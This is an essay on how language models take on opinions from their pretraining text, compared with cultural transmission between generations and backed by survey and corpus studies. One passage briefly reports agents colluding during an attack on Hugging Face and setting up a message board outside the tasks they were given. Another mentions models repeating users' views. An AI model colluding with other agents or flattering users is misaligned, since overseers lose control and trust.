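# Pretraining text as transmission from an older generation, and whose opinions language models mirror

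## How language models are trained and how culture passes between generations

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes the beginning of a sentence, a letter or a conversation, computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats the process with that word added. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their abilities come from an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people who had no part in building the model and wrote before it was released, often many years before. Along with grammar and facts, this writing contains opinions about God, divorce, taxes and how to raise children.

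Humans also pick up opinions from older people who are not their parents. Researchers who study cultural evolution call this oblique transmission, and they have worked out how it affects a population over time. Researchers can test its resemblance to pretraining because pollsters have asked the public the same questions for decades, and anyone can ask a model those questions.

### Predicting the next token

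Developers first pretrain a language model on a corpus, a body of text that includes web pages, books, news articles, forum threads, and computer code. Some developers now add text that other models produced. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones.

The model then receives a passage whose continuation is hidden, and it assigns a probability to each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually used. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It repeats this cycle over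 trillions of tokens.

Pretraining text has no labels showing which tokens carry grammar, facts or opinions, and the model is trained to predict all of them in the same way. A plural verb is likely after "the dogs", and "Paris" is likely after "the capital of France is". The likely continuation of "a mother with small children should" depends on who is writing.

When writers disagree, the penalty pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, minority views included, rather than towards a flat verdict for the majority. Suppose that 70 out of 100 writers continue a sentence with "wrong" and 30 with "right". A model that gives 99% to "wrong" and 1% to "right" gets an average penalty of 1.39, because the penalty is very large whenever the next word is "right". A model that gives 70% and 30% gets 0.61, the lowest average any split can get.

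Context changes those proportions. The same sentence about working mothers will end differently in a 1962 parish newsletter and a 2015 parenting forum, and the model lowers its penalty by using every cue that distinguishes them, such as vocabulary, spelling, a date or a bishop's name. It learns which opinions tend to follow which contexts. When a prompt contains few such cues, the probabilities blend many kinds of writers, giving more weight to those who left more text.

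A model with only this training is called a base model. The developer stops adding text to the training corpus at some date, usually months before release, and people then use the model for months or years.

### Post-training

Base models are awkward to use. If someone types a question, the model may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, commonly in two stages, to produce a tuned model, the kind nearly everyone uses.

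The first is imitation. The model trains on example requests, each paired with a good answer, and learns to produce similar answers by the same next-token procedure. Paid contractors and the developer's staff write many of the examples, following the developer's written guidelines, and other models write a growing share.

The second stage is preference optimisation. The model produces two or more answers to one request, and a judge picks the better. The judge may be a contractor, a user of the product, or another model that applies a list of principles from the developer. In one common version, the developer trains a separate program, a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores stands for the odds that a judge would prefer one to the other; a gap of 1 corresponds to a preference in about 73% of cases. Further training then makes high-scoring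 answers more probable. Other versions skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the judges' choices directly. (Many recent models also get training on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, which has less direct bearing on opinions.)

If the text splits 70–30 on a disputed question, pretraining rewards the model for matching that split. Preference optimisation can drive the model to give one answer nearly every time, even if only 70 out of 100 judges prefer it. A very large number of people wrote the pretraining corpus over decades, mostly without knowing they were supplying training material. The examples and judgements used for tuning come from a much smaller group who were recently paid and instructed to produce them. An opinion in a tuned model can come from either source, so it helps to look at base models separately.

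### Three paths of cultural transmission

The study of cultural evolution treats culture as socially learned information, such as the beliefs, skills, attitudes and norms that people get from one another. These become more or less common in a population over time. Two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, began the mathematical study of this process, and their first models appeared in 1973. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) describes how those models already allowed for learning from randomly chosen members of the group as well as from parents. Their 1981 book gave the field its standard vocabulary, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still uses.

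Vertical transmission is learning from one's parents. The usual example is religion, as when a child of churchgoers grows up to attend church. In 1982 Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues asked American students, their parents and their friends the same questions. The correlation between students and parents was .57 for religion and .32 for politics, while the correlations between friends were only .05 to .20.

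Oblique transmission is learning from members of an older generation other than one's parents, as when a pupil adopts a teacher's view of history. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman divided it further by how many people teach and how many learn. When a whole community of like-minded elders influences each young person, views become uniform and traditions last. Opinion can shift quickly when one teacher or celebrity reaches many young people, because the next one may hold different views.

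Horizontal transmission is learning from one's own generation, as when a teenager takes up smoking because friends smoke. *Model 6*, part of a tutorial in simulating cultural change, uses smoking as an example of conflicting paths of transmission, where parents push one way and peers the other.

Some authors define oblique transmission more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, for example, includes learning from peers. The narrower sense is more useful for language models because the age of the source is half of what is at issue. *Model 6* keeps its simulated generations strictly apart but acknowledges that real ones overlap, which blurs the line between an elder and a peer. A blogger fifteen years older than her reader could be counted as either. For text, at least, the date of writing is a more precise measure than "generation".

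The paths also differ in speed, mostly because a person can learn from many peers but has only two parents. *Vertical and horizontal transmission* simulates 5,000 people, with a favoured trait starting at a frequency of 1%. The trait spreads about as fast when each person learns from two peers as when each learns from two parents, and faster when each learns from five peers.

How much of a person's outlook comes by each path is a hard empirical question. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, updated the 1982 study with 1,905 students at an Australian university and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. Family resemblance was again strong for religiosity and political orientation. But in their simulations, influences from outside the circle of parents and friends predominated for left-wing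 views and the absence of religion in particular. This suggests that most of the students with no religion did not get that from the people closest to them. However, the sample came from a single university, and correlations of this sort cannot separate learning from shared genes, or a friend's influence from the tendency to choose friends who already agree.

### Why parents alone cannot explain the fall in Italian family size

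The textbook example showing that transmission from parents alone cannot explain cultural change is the fall in Italian women's fertility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's book, reports that the average fell from about five children to two in the nineteenth century. That date is too early, since *Patterns of reproductive behavior in transitional Italy* (Breschi, Fornasin and Manfredini, 2013) dates the decline from the end of that century to the early 1960s. In the 1961 census, women born before 1887 reported an average of 4.38 children, and women born between 1907 and 1911 reported 3.30. The two groups are roughly as far apart in age as mothers and daughters.

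If daughters had learned the proper size of a family only from their mothers (purely vertical transmission), large families would have taken over, because they produce more learners. Suppose half the mothers in a village have five children and half have two, all children are equally likely to survive and marry, and every daughter has as many children as her mother did. Five in seven of the next generation's mothers would come from large families, and 25 in 29 of the generation after that. In Italy, small families spread instead.

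Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman concluded that Italian women picked up the practice of having small families from peers and from other women of their mothers' generation, by horizontal and oblique transmission. Vertical transmission could explain the change if two well-fed children left more grandchildren than five hungry ones. According to the encyclopedia, this is implausible for Italy, where women could surely have raised more than two children to healthy adulthood.

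Outside sources were therefore necessary, but the model shows that they were not sufficient. If each woman had adopted the most common family size around her, large families would have persisted, since at the start they were the most common nearly everywhere. Women had to be inclined to adopt the small family while it was still rare in their circle. Some women already had small families. Breschi and colleagues find that in the earliest generations illiterate women had 5.1 children on average, while women with at least a middle-school certificate had little more than two.

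That gap also fits a rival economic explanation, which Colleran (2016) sets out in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. On this view, once wages reward schooling, parents do better to have few children and invest heavily in each, and copying others only spreads that information. She considers the economic and cultural accounts hard to tell apart with existing data because they often predict the same behaviour. The Italian case is therefore firm evidence against learning from parents alone, but weaker evidence about what replaced it.

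A later model by Yasuo Ihara and Feldman is more specific about who the outside sources are. *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) explains that in this model, the more education a population has, the more its young people learn from teachers instead of parents. People with few children have more time to reach teaching positions, so they are over-represented among those who pass traits on. Even a slight over-representation can make small families more common if schooling strongly raises the share of learning outside the family. Like people who write a great deal, the elders who teach in this model are not a representative sample, so the young drift away from the average of their elders.

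### The surveys, and the question

To say whose opinions a model has, one needs a record of what people think. Three survey programmes supply most of it.

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, runs the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 American adults. Pew recruits members by random sampling and questions them repeatedly, mostly online, on subjects from gun laws to family life. Because Pew also records each member's age, party, religion, income and schooling, researchers can compare a language model's answers with those of particular groups.

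The World Values Survey has run since 1981, repeating many of the same questions in rounds, called waves, about five years apart. National teams interview representative samples about religion, family, authority, work and politics. More than a hundred countries have taken part in at least one wave, and the seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022.

The International Social Survey Programme began in 1984 and links research institutes in more than forty countries. Each year its members run the same survey on one topic, such as religion or the roles of men and women in the family, and they return to that topic about a decade later. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answer with the answers people in one country gave in different decades.

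These records make it possible to determine, at least in part, whose opinions a model learns from its corpus and what period they come from. These two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose a model's view of marriage matches that of Americans in 1995 better than that of Americans today. The training text may be old, or it may be recent but written by people whose views resemble those of the public thirty years ago. A survey match alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the first would call for newer text while the second would call for text by other writers.

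## Pretraining as oblique transmission

Researchers in cultural evolution have a short equation for how much people learn from their parents and how much from other adults. With small changes, the equation also describes pretraining.

### A parent or some other elder

*Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space* (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019) models a very large population in which everyone has one of two variants of a trait, A or B. A newborn copies her mother with probability ρ (vertical transmission) or another adult of her mother's generation, picked at random, with probability 1 − ρ (oblique transmission).

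Let x be the share of adults with variant A. These adults have 1 + s children for every child of an adult with B, so s is A's reproductive advantage, and w = 1 + sx is the average over the population. The share of A in the next generation, x′, is

x′ = ρ · x(1 + s)/w + (1 − ρ) · x

The first term covers the children who copy their mothers. Mothers with A have more children, so A is more common among these children than among the adults. The second term covers the children who copy someone else, and how many children that person has makes no difference.

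If A is the large family in the Italian village, then x is 0.5, s is 1.5 (five children against two) and w is 1.75. If every daughter copies her mother, the share of large families rises to five in seven, or 71%, as before. If half the daughters copy another woman, it rises to 61%. If all of them do, it stays at 50%.

Random oblique copying therefore dilutes the advantage of large families, but cannot make small ones spread.

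Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, give parents a more active part. Each family has one parent and one child, so no trait gains from extra births. A parent with trait i passes it on directly with probability dᵢ. If that fails, the child copies a random member of society, who has trait i with probability qᵢ, the trait's share of the population. The child ends up like the parent with probability dᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)qᵢ, and unlike the parent with probability (1 − dᵢ)(1 − qᵢ). (Their role models include peers, so they use "oblique" more broadly than Ram and colleagues do.)

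Suppose a religious minority makes up 20% of a town. Minority parents pass on their faith directly 80% of the time, and majority parents 30% of the time. The remaining children copy a random person in the town. A minority child then has an 84% chance of adopting the minority faith, and a majority child has a 14% chance, so the minority grows to 28% in one generation. Bisin and Verdier prove that both traits survive in the long run if parents make less effort the more common their own trait is, and none once everyone has it. Parents can spend time with the child, but they can also influence which strangers the child is likely to copy by choosing the neighbourhood and the school.

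### Writers as elders, earlier models as parents

In pretraining, the newborn corresponds to a network whose weights usually start as random numbers, and the non-parental elders correspond to the people who wrote the corpus. The closest equivalent to a parent is an earlier model whose weights or outputs the developer reuses.

Some machine-learning researchers already talk this way. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) uses "parent model" for a model that developers train further to make a new one. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) applies the term "vertical transmission" to simulations in which each generation is a single neural agent that learns from the previous one.

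Such reuse is common. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites Meta's account of how it made two small Llama-3.2 models. Meta cut down a Llama-3.1 model, then used distillation, which means training the smaller model to imitate a larger model's output. Google likewise trained small Gemma-2 models on a larger model's predictions. Reusing weights is closer to genetic inheritance, while training on outputs is closer to upbringing.

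Models can pass traits to models trained on their output or built from them. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and twelve further models built on those two, and found traces of R1 in all fourteen. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model picked up another's preference by training on number sequences the other had produced. But inheritance is uneven. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested whether shared ancestry explains a pattern in how small models represent information internally, and found that it did not, since two models trained without any teacher ranked above the distilled Llama models on that pattern.

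The same kind of equation can roughly describe a new model's opinions. Let y be the share of human-written text on a question that favours opinion A, weighted by how often the text appears in training. Let p be the probability that the earlier model gives to A, and let ρ now be the weight of that model's output in the training mix. Averaged over contexts, the new model then gives A a probability of about ρp + (1 − ρ)y. If p is 0.8, y is 0.6 and ρ is 0.2, the result is 0.64. The earlier model also learned from people, so its output passes on human opinion indirectly, usually from an older corpus.

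Parts of this comparison come from existing work. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) write that language models help culture pass between individuals and generations because they are trained on both historical and contemporary text. They focus more on the next step, when people learn from chatbots. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare the models to print, markets and bureaucracies. They point out that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. On their account, humans create beliefs and values, and cultural technologies transmit and organise them.

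*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) treats the model more like a pupil. It bases further training on imitation and instruction, two ways people acquire their culture. It trains the model on simulated conversations and evaluates the results with the World Values Survey.

Neither Brinkmann and colleagues nor Farrell and colleagues divide the process into vertical and oblique transmission, and no published work appears to describe pretraining as oblique. This section treats the writers of pretraining text as non-parental elders and adapts the equation to a training mix. Both steps go beyond what the two groups of researchers wrote, and the researchers might not accept them.

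### Where the comparison strains

People choose whom to copy, and Brinkmann and colleagues list competence, success, prestige and similarity to the learner among the things that guide that choice. A model in pretraining has no such choice, because the developer's staff decide which sources to include and how often, and the model is trained on all of them. Children do not choose their schools either, so the parents Bisin and Verdier describe are a fair parallel for these staff. However, those parents want a child who shares their values, while a developer who filters web pages mostly wants clean, informative prose. Such a filter can still change the mix of opinions, because people who write that kind of prose may hold different views from people who don't.

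Each child in the equation of Ram and colleagues also ends up with either A or B, whereas a language model ends up with a probability for each, so a single model is better compared to a whole generation of children than to one child. When ρ is 0, the young as a group reproduce the proportions among their elders, much as a base model reproduces those in its text. The comparison fails if a user always takes the model's most probable answer, because a 60–40 split then becomes 100–0. Farrell and colleagues add that models are least accurate about whatever is rare in their training data, so even the probabilities may misrepresent the views of small minorities.

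The analogy with oblique transmission fits least well on timing. In the equation, children learn from one earlier generation, but a corpus can contain both Victorian sermons and forum posts written a month before collection ended. Some of the writers are younger than the people who will use the model. Recent text by people of the users' own age is close to horizontal transmission, so "oblique" describes the whole corpus only in the loose sense that all of it existed before the model.

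An elder can also change her mind after writing something down. If a teacher opposed divorce in 1970 and later came to accept it, her pupils today will hear the new opinion, but her articles from 1970 still contain the old one.

Oblique transmission can help a population recover from change faster than transmission from parents. *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents* (McElreath and Strimling, 2008) models a population whose environment changes at random, which makes all earlier behaviour useless. After a change, a few individuals work out the new best behaviour for themselves. They can pass it to any child if children imitate random adults, but only to their own if children imitate their parents. If language models trail the public, the age of their training text is therefore a more likely cause than the fact that it comes from people other than parents.

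*The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* rejects the idea of learning and describes training as a very fast kind of evolution in an environment made only of text. This distinction may matter for how models acquire grammar, but it matters less for their opinions, since people wrote the text.

### Repeating an opinion without holding it

Someone who thinks divorce is wrong takes that opinion to be true, can say why, and will object to the opposite view. Farrell and colleagues deny that language models do anything like this. They think the models have no conception of truth or falsity and simply generate text. A base model can continue a sermon against divorce and a column in favour of it equally well, much as a library can stock both without having a view. If they are right, it is misleading to say that a model adopts its elders' opinions.

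Part of this argument is now dated. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling them up would not change this. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on that work, still calls it a "category error" to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. But AI systems can now act in ways that a library can't. Guilbeault and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found one another during an attack on the company Hugging Face, set up a message board and colluded to do better on very hard tasks. Even so, a system can pursue a task without having any view on divorce, and Guilbeault and colleagues maintain that AI systems are not best understood as humanlike minds.

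Whether a language model holds opinions depends on what holding one requires. Some tuned models may qualify if it is enough to give the same answer however the question is worded and to defend it when challenged, but they may not if it takes understanding or a stake in the matter. Surveys cannot settle the question because they only record answers.

The comparison with oblique transmission does not depend on whether a language model believes the opinions it repeats, since people can pass on culture they do not believe in. A scribe who copies a heretical tract passes on the heresy even if he disagrees with it.

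Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, reason in a similar way about ChatGPT-3. They used material from earlier experiments with people, in which participants pass content along a chain, and found that the model, like people, favoured content that was negative, about threats, or in line with gender stereotypes. They took this as a sign that such content is widespread in the training data, which does not require the model to feel threatened by anything. (They inferred this from the output, though, and developers had also tuned the model, so the corpus is not the only possible source.)

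The objection does undermine the assumption that each model has one opinion. If a model is more like a library, its answer will depend on the context, so a survey has to specify that context. The most useful starting point is the default answer, the one a model gives when the question names no person, group, country or year. A model may not stick to its default answer in an argument, or act on it.

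### Three predictions and a rival explanation

If models get their opinions from the elders who wrote their text, they should resemble people who write rather than the whole population. Suppose 40 of the 100 adults in a town support a new law and 60 oppose it, but each supporter writes three pages about it and each opponent writes one. Two thirds of the pages are then in favor of the law, and a model trained on them should lean the same way. Support is 27 percentage points higher in the pages than in the town. This gap is the writer skew, which is the difference between the opinions of writers, weighted by how much of their text is in the corpus, and the opinions of the whole population at the same date. The prediction fails if base models match the general public better than the groups who write most.

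When public opinion changes, models should also lag behind it by roughly the age of their text, meaning the time between when the text was written and when the corpus was closed. A lagging model resembles an earlier state of the population, whichever way opinion has moved since. Where opinion has not changed, old text should cause no lag.

Writer skew can hide a lag. If writers tend to be ten years ahead of the public and their text is ten years old, the model will match today's public. Old text can also be a good guide to opinions on new disputes. Guilbeault and colleagues cite work by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, who used a language model trained on text from an earlier period to simulate partisans and could forecast their attitudes in later crises. Presumably the partisans applied existing loyalties to new events. A lag should therefore be easiest to see on questions where public opinion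 has changed, such as whether divorce is acceptable.

The third prediction is that changing the training corpus changes the opinions a model expresses. Of the three, it is the best test of cause and effect, because researchers can train two models in the same way on different text and compare their answers. If the answers stay the same when the balance of opinion in the text changes, the comparison with oblique transmission does not hold for opinions, though it may still hold for language. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest using the same method in history, altering the corpus to show how a culture might have looked under other influences.

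The main rival explanation is that post-training sets a model's opinions. Farrell and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people rate the outputs of current systems. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that using such ratings can have unintended effects, such as chatbots that express inflated political views. But they also report that models trained only on human text picked up a tendency to repeat users' stated views, so at least some of the apparent influence of raters can come from the corpus.

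If the rival explanation is right, tuned models should reflect the raters' views and the developer's guidelines, regardless of who wrote the corpus. They should show little lag, since the ratings are recent, and models that two companies tune from the same base model could have quite different opinions. Comparing a base model with the tuned model made from it is the most direct way to test which explanation is right. Even if the two differed greatly, the corpus would still have some influence, because raters can only choose among the answers a model produces, and a model will seldom express a view that is almost absent from its training text.

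## What opinions the corpus contains and whether models take them over

The share of pretraining text that expresses an opinion can differ from the share of the public that holds it. Some people write for a living or post online every day, many publish almost nothing, and developers collect only part of the text that exists. Models don't necessarily adopt the resulting balance of opinions.

### From a population to a corpus

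The equation for a new model's opinions used y for the share of human-written training text that favours an opinion. To work out y, divide the population into groups, such as graduates and everyone else. Let sᵢ be group i's share of the text, and aᵢ the share of its members who hold the opinion. If what each group writes reflects what its members think, then

y = Σ sᵢ · aᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. Support in the population, P, comes from the same sum with each group's share of the people, nᵢ, in place of sᵢ. The writer skew is the difference between the two:

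y − P = Σ (sᵢ − nᵢ) · aᵢ

Suppose graduates make up 30% of a country's adults but write 70% of its text, and that 65% of graduates and 45% of other adults support assisted dying. Support is then 51% among adults and 59% in the text, a skew of 8 percentage points. With two groups, the skew is the product of the 40-point gap between graduates' share of the text and their share of adults, and the 20-point gap between their support and other adults' support. If either gap is zero, there is no skew, so a corpus written almost entirely by graduates can still match the public on any question where graduates and others are equally likely to hold each view.

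The formula assumes that graduates who write think like graduates who don't. In the earlier example of the town with a new law, supporters wrote three pages for every one by opponents, and dividing the town by schooling or age would not remove that kind of skew. To allow for it, let aᵢ be the share of the group's text that favours the opinion, instead of the share of its members.

A group's share of the final corpus depends on how much it writes, how much of that the developer collects, how much gets through the filters, and how often the developer repeats it in training. These factors multiply, so if one group writes twice as much as another and its text gets through the filters twice as often, it ends up with four times the weight.

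The contents of a corpus can depend on which sources happen to be accessible. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes how a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 was made. Poland's National Library holds the best newspapers of the period, but its server blocked access to the text when Kocur collected the corpus, so all the newspapers in it come from other libraries' scans. Web corpora have gaps too, since they miss private messages and most pages behind a login.

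Filters then remove some of the text the developer has collected. One of Kocur's filters rejects files with too many Cyrillic letters, which removes badly scanned bilingual gazettes from Russian-ruled Poland. Another requires a minimum share of common Polish words. A stricter setting would have removed 373 files, including a large encyclopedia that Kocur considers the densest source on what an educated Pole of the time knew.

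*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) is the best-known study of how such filters treat different writers. OpenAI had filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier that favoured pages resembling books, Wikipedia and other reference text. Gururangan and colleagues built a similar filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. This is evidence about whose writing gets through one old filter, but it doesn't establish how much the filter changes the opinions in the corpus.

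Filtering may change the balance of opinion only modestly. In the assisted dying example, suppose a filter keeps half of what graduates write and a quarter of what others write. Graduates' share of the text rises from 70% to 82%, but support in the text rises only from 59% to 61%, because graduates already wrote most of the text and support differs by only 20 points between the two groups.

Finally, developers repeat some sources and reduce the weight of others. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books from before 1840, repeating texts from before the Han dynasty up to 2.5 times and halving the weight of the Buddhist and Daoist canons. The views on a page of the pre-Han texts can therefore count five times as much in training as those on a page of the canons.

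### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured the politics of training text directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They studied three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training sets do not overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining sets, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They had two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and used Gemma's label when the two labels differed.

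| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main part of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
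| Example answers | OLMo 3, imitation stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, preference stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every set, though about 95% of the pretraining documents are neither. The two post-training sets contain less political text, but the imbalance in it is larger.

The direction of this result is more certain than the exact ratios. The classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning text. They found 59% of the left-leaning and 75% of the right-leaning articles in a set of American news labelled by people, and 81% and 89% of such documents in a sample of OLMo's training data. Taken alone, these misses would make the true left-to-right ratios higher than the reported ones. The effect of false positives is harder to assess because neutral documents are so common. If the classifiers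 wrongly labelled just 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as political, those errors would make up almost a third of the documents counted as political. Ceron and colleagues also estimated the leaning of three of the pretraining sets without a classifier, using the known leanings of the news outlets in them, and again found a lean to the left.

Left-leaning documents deal more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxes, Christianity, gun laws and abortion. A ratio of 1.77 therefore does not mean that 64% of the text on any particular question leans left. The ratio also does not measure writer skew, which would require comparing the documents with public opinion at the time they appeared.

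Ceron and colleagues compared text with models on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, the environment, and law and order. They used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to classify whether each document supported or opposed a policy. A corpus's stance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two, so 75 in favour and 25 against gives 0.5. They tested the models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They presented each statement in six wordings with twelve sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers for each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement.

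The correlation between the text's stances and the model's averages 0.88. Pythia's 0.66 is not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The OLMo 3 base model already has correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 with its two pretraining sets, so the match does not depend on post-training.

These correlations are high, but each rests on only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Correlation also measures only whether two sets of stances rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A model whose stances were twice as strong as those in its pretraining text on every issue would still correlate perfectly with it.

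A model's views are also hard to trace to its own corpus because the stances of the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If OLMo 3 correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with another corpus at 0.96, then OLMo 3 must correlate with that other corpus at 0.77 or more, even if it never trained on it. Anything else with a similar pattern across the eight issues, possibly including public opinion, would also correlate with the model. Ceron and colleagues note that their results are associations and do not show that changing the text would change the model to match.

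Filtering seems unlikely to be the main reason English training text leans left. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues regard as the least curated of the four corpora, lean the same way as the two OLMo sets on every issue, though the corpora differ reliably in how strongly they lean on foreign and economic policy. Dolmino 3, the more heavily filtered of the OLMo sets, also has a slightly lower left-to-right ratio than Dolma 3. A proper check would compare the same text before and after filtering.

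### The training text or the public

If a model takes its opinions from its training text, it should follow that text where writers and the public disagree. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) tested this using an existing survey of Americans' views on 32 Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. One case was about whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

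Xu and colleagues asked eight tuned models the same questions, 30 times per case, and recorded how often each supported the Court. They then searched five public corpora by keyword for documents on each case. For a case about lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier version of the OLMo corpus. They had Llama-3-70B rate how far each document supported the Court's decision on a scale from 1 to 5, and took the average rating as the corpus's position on the case.

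Two OLMo models correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, both highly significant, and neither correlated significantly with the American public or with either party. These results are the most informative because OLMo was the only one of the eight model families known to have trained on exactly the corpus it was compared with. For the others, Xu and colleagues had to approximate the training corpus, and OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o trained on. GPT-4o still matched three of the corpora significantly better than it matched any of the human groups, probably because large collections of English web text resemble one another.

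Some models do not fit the pattern. The opinions of Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with its approximate corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Those of T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public. BLOOMZ, which trained on many languages, matched none of the corpora, and Xu and colleagues suggest that its opinions may come from text in languages other than English.

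Llama-3-70B rated the documents and was also one of the models tested, which could inflate the main result. If it tends to read its own leanings into ambiguous documents, the opinions in the corpora will appear closer to those of Llama-3-70B and any model that leans the same way. Xu and colleagues compared its ratings with their own on 80 documents and found a rank correlation of 0.68, which is good but does not rule out this bias. A correlation of 0.63 also accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases.

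Still, this is better evidence for writer skew than a comparison with text alone, because the OLMo models' opinions were closer to Dolma's than to the public's where the two differed. Supreme Court rulings may be a favourable case for finding this skew, though. Lawyers, activists and journalists presumably write most of the text about them, so the gap between writers and the public could be unusually wide.

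### Training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a different corpus produces different opinions. They took small models that had already finished pretraining and trained them further on left-leaning or right-leaning news or social media posts. They then gave the models statements from a popular political questionnaire. The models generally moved towards the side whose text they were trained on, but most did not move far.

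The direction of the shift supports a causal effect of text on opinion. Its small size could mean that a model's opinions are hard to change once pretraining has formed them, or only that the partisan text was a small addition to a much larger corpus. If the model effectively averages over all its training text, a few extra pages barely change y in the equation. As Xu and colleagues note, experiments with further training provide little evidence about the first phase of pretraining, and repeating that phase with altered text is expensive.

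### Models trained only on old text

A few groups have taken on that expense for a different reason, to build models that contain no information from after a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, which is nearly twice as large and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

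If pretraining passes on opinions, these models should express the attitudes of people who published in their period. Those people were not typical of their time either. Scanned books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, and few housemaids or farm labourers wrote any of them.

Training on old text limits models' knowledge of later events. Luo and colleagues gave several such models short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how badly they predicted the wording. Prediction error rose for events around and after each model's cutoff, while a modern Llama model did not show this rise. In a more tightly controlled experiment, Liu trained small models by the same recipe on Chinese corpora with different end dates, then tested them on a chronicle of the imperial court. With training text up to about 1840, the chronicle's entries for later years took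 a third more bits per character to predict than entries up to 1820, after adjusting for how well a modern model predicted them. Adding later court records to the corpus cut the difference to 16%.

But some text written after the cutoffs gets into the training data. Talkie has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and even the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a journal that the library had dated by its first issue. Facts like these are easy to spot because they can be dated. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, it is much harder to tell whether later social values have got in as well, since an unusually liberal answer about women's work could come from a later text or from a reformer writing in 1910.

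Modern opinions can also enter a model through tuning. Levine and colleagues built Talkie's first example answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in preference optimisation and trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, which they accept made its behaviour less true to its time. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every answer in TypewriterLM's tuning data to take its words from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of common function words. For both models, the base version is the better place to look for period opinions.

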